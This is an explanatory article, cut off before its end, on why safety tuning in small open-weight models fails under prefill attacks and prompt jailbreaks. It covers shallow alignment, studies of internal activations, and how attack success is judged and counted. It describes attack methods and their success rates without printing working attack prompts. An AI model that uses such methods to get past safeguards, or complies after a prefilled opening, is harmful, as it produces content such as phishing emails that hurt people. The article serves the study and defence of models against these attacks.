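# How well safety tuning in small open-weight language models withstands prefill and jailbreak attacks

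## How models are taught to refuse, and who controls an open-weight model

Small open-weight language models are text-generating programs that anyone can download and run on a laptop or phone. Their developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email (a message that poses as a bank or employer to trick the reader into giving up a password or making a payment). This training is called safety tuning, and two fairly easy methods often get past it. In a prompt jailbreak, the user rewords or extends the request until the model complies. In a prefill attack, the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. How well safety tuning holds up depends on what the training does to the model and how much of the process the attacker can change.

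### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so that an answer grows one token at a time. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the token at position t as

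```
P(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t-1))
```

where x is the user's request and y_1 to y_(t-1) are the tokens of the answer so far. The model has no separate record of which of those earlier tokens it generated. They are input like the rest, whoever put them there.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since real documents do both. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which treats the text as a request and responds. Almost everyone who chats with a model uses this kind. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 small models and excluded base models because they interpret requests poorly and carry high safety risks without further training.

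An instruction-tuned model also needs a way to distinguish the user's words from its own. The chat template provides marker tokens for this, which software wraps around each part of a conversation. In Gemma 4, Google's current family of open-weight models, each turn begins with a marker and a role name (system, user or model) and ends with another marker, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. The system turn holds standing instructions from the application's developer. The software joins all the turns into one sequence that stops just after the opening of the model's turn, and whatever the model generates next is its answer. In Gemma 3 and earlier, every instruction-tuning example has the same markers as a conversation at run time, according to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*. This training teaches the model to associate one part of the sequence with its own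 side of the conversation.

The template doesn't enforce who writes which part of the conversation, and ordinary applications routinely write in the model's role. When Gemma 4 requests an outside tool, such as a weather service, the application runs the tool and adds the result under the model's role, and the model continues from there. Google also suggests adding an empty "thinking" section to the prompt when the larger Gemma 4 models produce private reasoning even though that feature is switched off. In Google's sample text for fine-tuning, this section comes directly after the opening of the model's turn. Text in that position is called a prefill, and this example is harmless.

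### Training a model to refuse

A base model trained on enough web text can probably continue a phishing email about as readily as a newsletter. Safety tuning has to teach the model to refuse the phishing email while still writing the newsletter as well as before.

Safety tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests and pair each with the answer they want, which is a helpful one if the request is harmless. For a request to write a fake bank email, the answer is a short refusal, perhaps with an offer to explain how to spot such emails. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the probability of each token in the example answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to far less text that is chosen much more carefully.

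Preference training comes next and works on comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. If the request is harmful, the refusal should win; if it is harmless, the helpful answer should, which discourages the model from refusing everything. Developers then have two common ways to use the comparisons:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then adjusts the language model to maximise predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point.
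- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model.

Training methods differ between developers. OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning and then a large amount of reinforcement learning to its two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. This training aimed to align the models with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, and to teach them to reason and use tools before answering. Refusal was therefore one of several behaviors the models learned, and it is stored in the same parameters as the others. The models have no separate component that checks requests against a list of forbidden subjects.

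Safety training shifts the probabilities of the tokens a model might produce. According to Struppek and colleagues, it often teaches a model to give refusal tokens a high probability immediately after a harmful prompt. For the phishing request, an apology becomes a much more likely opening than a subject line. Once the model has begun to apologize, the rest of the refusal follows easily because the earlier tokens make it more likely. Researchers use the term "shallow alignment" for safety tuning that changes little beyond those first few tokens.

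### Open weights and small models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, so that others can run it on their own machines, as heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* explains. They can also alter it. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because developers often keep the training data and training code private.

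"Small" has no settled meaning. Wang and colleagues use it for models with roughly 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Here the limit is about 8 billion, which includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in many safety experiments.

Memory is what mostly decides whether a given machine can run a given model. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so 8 billion of them take 16 GB before anything else. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, cuts this to a half or a quarter at some cost in quality. Google gives these approximate requirements for Gemma 4:

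| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Phone version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 11.4 GB | 5.7 GB | 2.9 GB | 1.1 GB |
| E4B | 17.9 GB | 8.9 GB | 4.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 12B | 26.7 GB | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | none |
| 26B A4B | 57.7 GB | 28.8 GB | 14.4 GB | none |
| 31B | 69.9 GB | 34.9 GB | 17.5 GB | none |

The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". These models have 2 and 4 billion effective parameters plus large lookup tables, and the memory figures imply totals nearer 5 and 8 billion, which still count as small. The 26B A4B model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, in this case about 4 billion parameters. All 26 billion must be held in memory, so it needs the hardware of a large model.

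Google's figures include a 20% allowance for overhead but leave out memory for the text the model is processing, which can take more memory than the weights. For the older Gemma 3 4B at 4 bits, UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives 2.8 GB with about 4,000 tokens of text and 14 GB with 128,000. A phishing email is a few hundred tokens long, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

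A recent phone can run the smallest models, and an ordinary laptop can run all of the small ones at 4 bits. Google released E2B and E4B for Android and iOS devices in April 2026, and the 12B model for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory in June, according to *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026). Google was still building on Gemma 4 in December, with a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Gemma had passed one billion downloads across all versions by August, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026).

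Alibaba's counterpart is Qwen, whose Qwen3.5 series includes models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, the last slightly over the limit. VentureBeat reports that these small models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. The Qwen team recommends the 2B model for prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning and research. The newer Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, is another mixture of experts. It activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters and works with popular local tools such as Ollama and llama.cpp, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). At 4 bits, its weights alone take up about 17.5 GB.

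Microsoft makes the Phi family to run on a device without a cloud connection and publishes it under the permissive MIT licence. Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a 2026 addition covered by VentureBeat, is well over the size limit. Meta's Llama 3 generation includes models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are old but still common in experiments. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, so neither is small.

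### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Most people use a language model that runs on a company's servers, where the company controls every step between request and answer. It can filter both, so that a phishing email the model wrote never reaches the user. It can keep logs and use them to spot an account that asks for several hundred variations on a bank's security notice. It can also retrain the model when someone publishes a new jailbreak, close accounts, or withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a US export control order, as ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) recount in *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*.

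None of this applies to a downloaded copy. A developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it out, so Struppek and colleagues say open-weight models must rely mainly on the refusals trained into them. Wang and colleagues point out that misuse is also much harder to trace when the model runs offline and no calls pass through a company's servers. A developer can publish a better-tuned version, but nobody has to switch to it, and the old files still work. Most of the developer's control therefore comes before release. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI postponed the gpt-oss models over security concerns, as heise online notes.

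Small models can also be hard to protect with a filter, even when a company building one into a phone app wants to add one. A strong filter is often itself a language model, and Wang and colleagues observe that phones and similar devices have little computing power to spare for one. The app may then have little protection beyond the model's own refusals.

### Three levels of access

What an attacker can do depends on which parts of the process they control, and three levels cover the attacks that matter here.

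At the lowest level of access, the attacker controls only the request. They can reword it, add to it or spread it over several turns, but someone else's software applies the chat template and lets the model write its answer from the start. Prompt jailbreaks require only this level of access. Users of a hosted chatbot have it, and so do users of an app built on an open-weight model, as long as they stay inside the app.

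At the next level of control, the attacker can write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this, as can customers of some hosted services whose developer interface has a setting for it. It requires no model training, no knowledge of the model's internals and no more memory than ordinary use.

The highest level is control of the weights, which includes the other two. An attacker with this control can alter the model until it stops refusing. One way is fine-tuning, which Google warns takes drastically more memory than running the model. An attacker can often avoid this by downloading a copy that someone else has already altered. Struppek and colleagues used such a copy of Gemma 3 27B to write the prefills they tried on other models.

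Security researchers more often sort attacks into black-box, grey-box and white-box. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, a grey-box attacker also sees the probability of each token, and a white-box attacker sees everything inside the model. The three levels above are based instead on what the attacker can change, so a white-box attack can still be an attack on the request only. The white-box attacks in that study, for example, use the model's internals to search for a string of text, which is then added to the end of the user's request.

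## What a prefill attack is and why it works

Small models that refuse almost every plainly worded harmful request often comply when the user has already written the start of the answer. The best-known explanation, shallow alignment, is that safety tuning has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response, which a prefill skips. This explains much of the evidence, but experiments from 2026 suggest that it is only part of the reason prefills work.

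### Where the model takes over

Struppek and colleagues define a prefill attack as fixing the first k tokens of the answer in advance, as a sequence they write ŷ_1 to ŷ_k. The model's own generation then starts at position k+1:

```
y_(k+1) ~ P( · | x, ŷ_1, ..., ŷ_k )
```

As before, x is the request, and "~" means that the software draws the next token from that distribution. The weights and the request are the same as in ordinary use, but the text after the marker that opens the model's turn is different.

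For the phishing request, the prefill might be a sentence agreeing to write the email, or the first words of the email itself. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) call a short affirmative opening a fixed prefill, and one that runs to several sentences or part of the answer a deep prefill. Their deep prefills are 500 tokens long, which is longer than most phishing emails, so an attacker who could supply that much text would have little need for the model. Researchers use deep prefills mainly to test whether a model can still stop when it is well into a harmful answer.

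Prefilling also has legitimate uses. A developer who wants machine-readable output can start the answer with an opening bracket, and the model will usually continue in that format. In 2024 Anthropic offered an interface for prefilling its Claude models' answers to give "better steerability", as Qi, Panda and colleagues note in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Legitimate and harmful prefills work the same way, so a program that runs a downloaded model can't block one and allow the other without judging the content.

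A prompt jailbreak changes x, and the model still writes the whole answer. Some prompt jailbreaks try to elicit the same affirmative opening that a prefill supplies. The GCG attack, for example, searches for text that, when added to the request, makes the model as likely as possible to begin by agreeing. With an open-weight model, an attacker can skip the search and insert the agreement directly, as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out in *Sockpuppetting* (2026). Tampering changes P itself, so the altered model answers plain requests too. A prefill doesn't change the model, so the attacker has to supply one for each answer.

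### The early demonstration

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of the attack. Vega and colleagues assumed only that the attacker could get a next-token prediction for any input. Earlier work on jailbreaks had assumed that the attacker could write only in the user's part of the chat template. That is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, but Vega and colleagues argued that it makes little sense for a model on the attacker's own machine.

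The tests covered the chat versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, two open-weight model families, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 485 test requests came from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. One set of prefills contained only an agreement to the request. The other set also included the first few words of the requested content, breaking off mid-sentence. The idea was that a model completing a half-written sentence would have trouble switching to a refusal. A base model with no safety tuning generated these longer prefills after being given 15 examples.

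Llama-2 7B complied with almost no harmful requests without a prefill. One of the researchers judged 35% of its answers harmful when the prefill was only the bare agreement, and 91% with the longer prefill. An automatic classifier marked about 85% of Vicuna 7B's answers as harmful with either prefill, so the extra words made little difference. The two model families evidently differed in how easily they could still refuse after agreeing.

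The attack was also quick. Generating prefills in batches took about a second per request, compared with one or two hours for an optimised prompt, and the researchers expected that a person could write a prefill in under a minute. They cautioned that the harmful answers were often poor, with only general or even incorrect information.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a model can do well in ordinary safety tests and still fail under a prefill. Suppose that a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests. After a refusal opening, 1% of its answers turn harmful anyway. After a compliant opening, 90% do. These numbers are invented. The overall rate of harmful answers is then

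```
P(harm) = P(refusal opening) × P(harm | refusal opening)
        + P(compliant opening) × P(harm | compliant opening)
        = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90
        = 2.8%
```

An attacker who prefills a compliant opening raises the probability of such an opening to 1, so the rate of harm becomes 90%.

Now suppose the developer trains the model further so that it often recovers from a compliant opening, and the 90% falls to 20%. The rate of harmful answers under prefill also falls to 20%, but the ordinary rate only falls from 2.8% to 1.4%. On a benchmark of 330 requests, that is a drop from about nine harmful answers to about five, which could easily be due to chance. With a prefill, the number would drop from 297 to 66.

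Ordinary testing can even rank models in the wrong order. A developer could leave the 90% alone and train the model to open with a refusal 99.9% of the time:

| Model | Refusal openings | Harm after a compliant opening | Harm in ordinary testing | Harm under prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 90% | 2.8% | 90% |
| Trained to recover | 98% | 20% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Trained to refuse more often | 99.9% | 90% | 1.1% | 90% |

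The last model has the best score in ordinary testing and is as exposed to prefills as the original.

The example assumes that a compliant opening has the same effect whether the attacker or the model writes it. A model probably writes such openings most often for milder or more ambiguous requests, so the two rates could differ.

### The shallow-alignment argument

Qi and colleagues argued that real safety tuning produces models much like the original one in the table. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B because both have a published base model to compare with the safety-tuned version. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

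Refusals tend to open with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

Next, they showed that a refusal opening prevents most harmful answers even in a model that has had no safety tuning. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers prefilled an apology followed by a statement of inability, the rate fell to 2.1%. The least effective of the five refusal openings they tried reduced it to 16.4%. The most effective opening for base Gemma-7B reduced its rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A text predictor would be expected to behave this way, because documents that begin with a refusal seldom go on to do what they have just refused. A model can therefore do well on a developer's safety tests even if training only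 raises the probability of a few opening words.

The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that training takes it. For that, the researchers compared the tuned and base models token by token, using a measure called Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities, P from the tuned model and Q from the base model, it is

```
KL(P || Q) = sum over all tokens v of  P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )
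```

The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose that the tuned model in the worked example opens with a refusal 98% of the time and its base model 10% of the time. With only two outcomes, refusal or no refusal, and natural logarithms, the divergence at the opening is about 2.2. If, after a compliant opening, the tuned model continues with harmful content 90% of the time and the base model 92%, the divergence there is about 0.003.

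Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to all 330 instructions. They then ran the base and tuned versions of each model on those answers and measured how much their next-token predictions diverged at every position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, where the tuned models predicted nearly the same next tokens as the base models.

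If that is right, a prefill long enough to get past the opening should restore much of the base model's behaviour, and it did. When the researchers prefilled the start of each harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero without a prefill to 42% with 5 tokens, 52% with 10, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. Most of the rise came in the first five tokens, as expected. The rate then levelled off below the 68.6% that the base model reached with no prefill. If 40 harmful tokens had fully restored the base model's behaviour, the tuned model should have reached at least that rate, so some of the effect of safety tuning probably extended further into the answer.

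Other attacks work for the same reason. GCG directly targets the opening words of the answer. Another attack samples many answers under varied settings until one starts without a refusal. If 2% of openings are compliant, as in the worked example, 50 independent tries would give a 64% chance of at least one compliant opening.

### Why training does not teach recovery

A model needs examples of answers that start badly and then turn into a refusal to learn to recover from a harmful opening. According to Qi and colleagues, neither of the usual stages of training supplies them. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and they don't normally write half a phishing email and then decline to continue. In RLHF, a reward model scores answers generated by the language model. Once the language model nearly always opens with a refusal, almost none of those answers begin with harmful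 text, so training has almost nothing to penalise.

DPO has the same weakness, even though it trains directly on harmful answers as the rejected half of each pair. Its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case in which training cuts the probability of the first harmful token to zero and leaves every later token at probability 1. The harmful answer then has probability zero, which minimizes the loss, but a user who supplies the first token still gets the rest.

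Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the first tokens of a refusal produce larger training updates than later ones. In fine-tuning, each token of the example answer raises its own score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The base model gives the first tokens of a refusal a low probability, so their updates are large. After a few words of apology, it can already predict much of what comes next, so later tokens contribute less. Lyu and colleagues prove that under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the updates from late tokens shrink towards zero if the base model is nearly certain of them.

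Real models only roughly meet that condition. In base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but it levels off nearer 0.5 than 1. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, which can be worded in many ways. That seems fair, and much of the updating at later tokens probably affects the wording of the refusal. Still, the measurements show that updates get weaker along the answer, whereas under the theorem they would almost vanish. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that updates concentrate on early tokens in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and attributes this to the fact that all three compute their losses sequentially.

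The missing examples are probably the more serious problem. Stronger updates on the later tokens of a refusal would teach the model to continue a refusal, but not to stop halfway through writing a phishing email. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples that break off a harmful answer and refuse, the success rate of attacks with a 40-token prefill fell from 57% to 4.5%, which is good evidence that the lack of such examples was a cause of the weakness.

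### What happens inside the model

Measurements of internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, suggest that a model that complies under a prefill still recognizes the request as harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the activations at the last token of the request. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, but only 3 with a short affirmative prefill. The classifier's harm score averaged 0.98 for the requests the model complied with, the same as for requests it refused without the prefill, and about 0.06 for harmless requests.

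As Kwon points out, the prefill could not have changed that score, because the model processes text from left to right and its activations at the end of the request don't depend on anything after it. The result does rule out the possibility that the model complied only when it had failed to detect the harm in the request.

Yang and colleagues tracked one signal associated with harm and another associated with refusal through each token of the prefill and into the generated text. Both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end of it, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still above that level. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that information about harm remains available very deep into an answer. Partway through a harmful answer, they inserted the markers that normally open the model's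 turn. A simple classifier could detect the harm from the activations at those markers with over 99.5% accuracy, and many models began to refuse when generation continued from there.

So the information is present, but the model continues anyway. The prefill may actively suppress a safety mechanism, or the model may just be continuing the text, as any language model would. Kwon tried to distinguish these explanations by interfering with attention, the process by which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. Blocking attention from the first few generated tokens back to the prefill raised the refusal rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the input was blocked instead, the refusal rate was 1%.

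Kwon then ran the same test on the base version of the model, which has no safety tuning for the prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% of answers to 25%, while the comparison block left it at 64%. A base model with 7 billion parameters behaved similarly. The prefill's effect on the answer therefore seems to come mostly from ordinary text prediction. Safety tuning does contribute something, because when the block made compliance less likely, the tuned model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. But most of the compliance remained despite the block, so attention from those early tokens can't be the whole mechanism.

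These experiments also give a better idea of how many tokens count as "the first few". Kwon added the model's internal harm signal back at different places in the answer. Adding it over the prefill and roughly the first seven generated tokens brought refusals back to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it only where generation starts gave 9%, and adding it over the second half of the answer gave 6%, even at double strength. The same intervention restored refusals in 86% of cases after a one-word affirmative prefill, but in no more than 12% after a long one that committed the model to a detailed answer.

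Evidence of this kind needs careful controls, because almost any disturbance can stop a model from continuing the text it was given. When Kwon replaced the activations at the start of generation with those from a harmful request, refusals returned to 100%, but activations from a harmless request had the same effect. In Gemma 4 E4B, Yang and colleagues found that restoring the refusal signal stopped nearly all the attacks they tried, but so did changes in random directions. Random changes worked much less well in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, so the evidence that a fading refusal signal matters is stronger for those models.

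### Where depth is not enough

The models that Qi and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, but the weakness persists in current small models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a short affirmative prefill raised Gemma 4 E4B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues report that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% across the models they tested without added defences, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

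Several findings are harder to explain by depth alone. What a prefill commits the model to evidently matters at least as much as whether it avoids a refusal. If safety tuning consisted only of a refusal opening, any other opening should defeat it. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill on recent open-weight models, mostly large ones. Across six of them, a general statement of willingness succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, while one that named the request succeeded 47.1% of the time. More elaborate prefills, such as imitation system messages, did better still. In Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an affirmative opening that promised a harmless piece of writing produced no harmful instructions, while the ordinary attack produced them 47% of the time.

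Models of similar size and age also differ a great deal in how often prefill attacks succeed. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple affirmative prefills on each of 100 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if any of the three worked. They succeeded on 22% of requests with Gemma-7B, 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 99% with Qwen3-8B. The Gemma-7B figure is hard to reconcile with the shallow-alignment account, since a Gemma-7B model was one of the two in which Qi and colleagues had found the divergence concentrated at the start of the response. The studies used different requests and judges, and Qi and colleagues prefilled harmful text, while Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used prefills that only agreed to the request. That difference in prefills may explain much of the gap between the results. If so, a model can be shallow by the divergence measure and still refuse after a prefill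 that only agrees to comply.

The failure can also start partway through an answer. Lyu and colleagues gave models a partial answer that began with a proper refusal, sometimes a long one, followed by a short harmful passage. The models could still continue from the harmful passage. This conflicts with the shallow-alignment account, under which a model should be safe once its opening words are safe. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying weakness is a model's tendency to continue whatever it has most recently begun, anywhere in the answer.

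Reasoning models generate working before their final answer, and an attacker can prefill either part. When Struppek and colleagues placed prefills at the start of the working of gpt-oss-120b, an attacker allowed to try every kind of prefill got a harmful answer to only 25% of requests. Usually the model went on to explain why the request was not allowed and then refused. According to the shallow-alignment account, ordinary training does not teach models to recover from a bad start in this way. When the researchers left the working empty and prefilled the final answer, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests. Small reasoning models may behave differently.

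### Later measurements of divergence

Later studies plotted divergence by token position for other kinds of alignment and found different patterns. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models to work through the safety of a request. Their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the output on safety data and low on general tasks. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to assess the user's intent and state a decision before replying. Training added divergence throughout the assessment, which peaked near the decision and then faded.

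Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, adjusted all the tokens of an answer together as the model ran, without changing its weights. For the harmful request they plotted, the divergence between the adjusted and original answers was spread fairly evenly across the answer and was somewhat higher towards the end. They also tested prefill attacks on the safety-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, using 50 harmful requests. Sampling many answers and keeping the best one did not protect the model, and attacks succeeded more often as the prefill grew longer. No attacks succeeded when they used their own method.

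These results show that a text predictor's safety behaviour can extend beyond the opening of its response. They do not overturn Qi and colleagues' finding, because all three studies measured special methods rather than the ordinary safety tuning of a current small model. Divergence is also an imperfect guide to safety because it reflects any change in the predictions, including changes of style. A large divergence along a refusal would not show how a model behaves halfway through a phishing email.

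### An amended account

The evidence fits better if the outcome of an attack depends on two competing tendencies. Pretraining gives every language model a strong tendency to continue the text it has, which a longer or more specific prefill strengthens. Safety tuning adds a tendency to refuse, which in most models is strongest at the start of the answer. How far it extends past the start depends on whether training included chances to recover from a harmful opening. In reasoning models, it can be strong in the reasoning but weak in the final answer. On this view, shallow alignment is the common case in which the tendency to refuse fades quickly.

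The 90% in the worked example therefore depends on the prefill's content, length and position. A model that resists one affirmative sentence may have learned to recover from prefills in general, or that particular sentence may just happen not to work on it. Testers can distinguish these cases only by trying many different prefills, and the rate they report will depend partly on how many they tried.

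## What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack yields a harmful answer. For an attacker who gets up to K tries at each request, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it in a way that amounts to

```
ASR = (1/n) × number of requests q_i with J(q_i, y_it) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K
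```

Here n is the number of requests, y_it is the model's answer to request q_i on try t, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Researchers choose the requests, the judge, how harmful an answer must be to count, and K. Because of differences in these choices, two papers can correctly report success rates of 90% and 30% for the same attack on the same model.

### The requests

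Struppek and colleagues rely mainly on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also use the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which range from disinformation and hate to non-violent crime. StrongREJECT is closer to phishing, which matters because models refuse harmful requests more reliably on some subjects than on others. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models tools and an isolated computer. The models complied with 18.9% of scam requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

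Scores reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests. The original procedure applies 16 attack methods to them and judges the responses with a classifier built on Llama-2-13B. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives models the same requests directly and uses a different classifier, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains. A model that refuses nearly every request on the leaderboard could therefore still fail often under the original procedure.

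Small sets also leave a wide margin of error. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. With ClearHarm's 179 requests, the interval is still about 43% to 57%. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists prompt sampling, judge errors and varying answers to the same prompt as sources of substantial uncertainty in its own results.

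### The judge

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. A program looks for stock refusals, such as an apology, and counts any answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this keyword matching with a classifier trained on human preferences and with a judge model, Qwen3-30B, that followed scoring instructions from StrongREJECT. They ran eight prompt jailbreaks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. These are the average success rates for three of the attacks:

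| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 selected answers to the translated requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier was stricter than the Qwen3 judge on fiction and far more lenient on translation, so neither was consistently the stricter judge. The study had no independent human labels for individual answers, so it could not count each judge's mistakes.

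Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used human labels to check six current judges. Five of them need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same "uncensored" version of Qwen for all five because it was less likely to refuse to grade harmful text. JADES, which divides the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3%. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, which rely mainly on a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

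A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can make it look better than it is. In Mu's second dataset, people had labelled 73 of 330 answers as successes, so a judge that always reported failure would have agreed with them 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge agreed 85.5% of the time. Its other scores imply that it reported about 85 successes, of which about 30 were false, and missed about 18 real ones. It would have put the overall attack success rate at 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, because many of its errors cancelled out, but they might not do so on another attack.

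In a prefill attack, the attacker's own words may already be harmful, and a judge could mistake them for the model's output. Struppek and colleagues therefore gave their judges only the request and the text that the model generated.

### Helping and merely not refusing

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed their judge to measure how much an answer helps. It first decides whether the answer is a refusal. If not, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings:

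```
score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8
```

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. Any refusal scores 0. A complete phishing email that could pass for a real bank notice might get 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, for a score of 0.875. A vague paragraph about banks and passwords might get 2 for each, for a score of 0.25.

A success rate also needs a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Struppek and colleagues used a different judge model to rate helpfulness from 0 to 5 and required at least 4. For their main figures, a second judge, which answered only yes or no, also had to agree. Mu counted answers as successes even if people had labelled them only partly successful. Mu could therefore count a half-useful phishing email that Struppek and colleagues would not.

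The distinction between helping and not refusing matters especially for small models, which may stop refusing but still be unable to do what the user wants. A small model can agree to write the email and then repeat one sentence, go off topic or leave out anything that would make the message work. Souly and colleagues found that earlier evaluation methods significantly overstated how effective jailbreaks were. Their explanation is that jailbreaks that get past safety tuning tend to make the model less capable.

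StrongREJECT doesn't fully solve the problem, because wrong instructions can be specific and convincing. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers they collected were factually correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This argument is weaker for a 2-billion-parameter model than for the large models they mainly discuss. Factual accuracy matters less for phishing messages, which depend more on persuading the reader than on technical facts.

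Correct help may also add little to what a person could already do. An attack success rate does not measure "uplift", the term the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* uses for how much an answer helps someone do a thing that would have been impossible, slower or less certain without it.

### The number of tries

If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

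```
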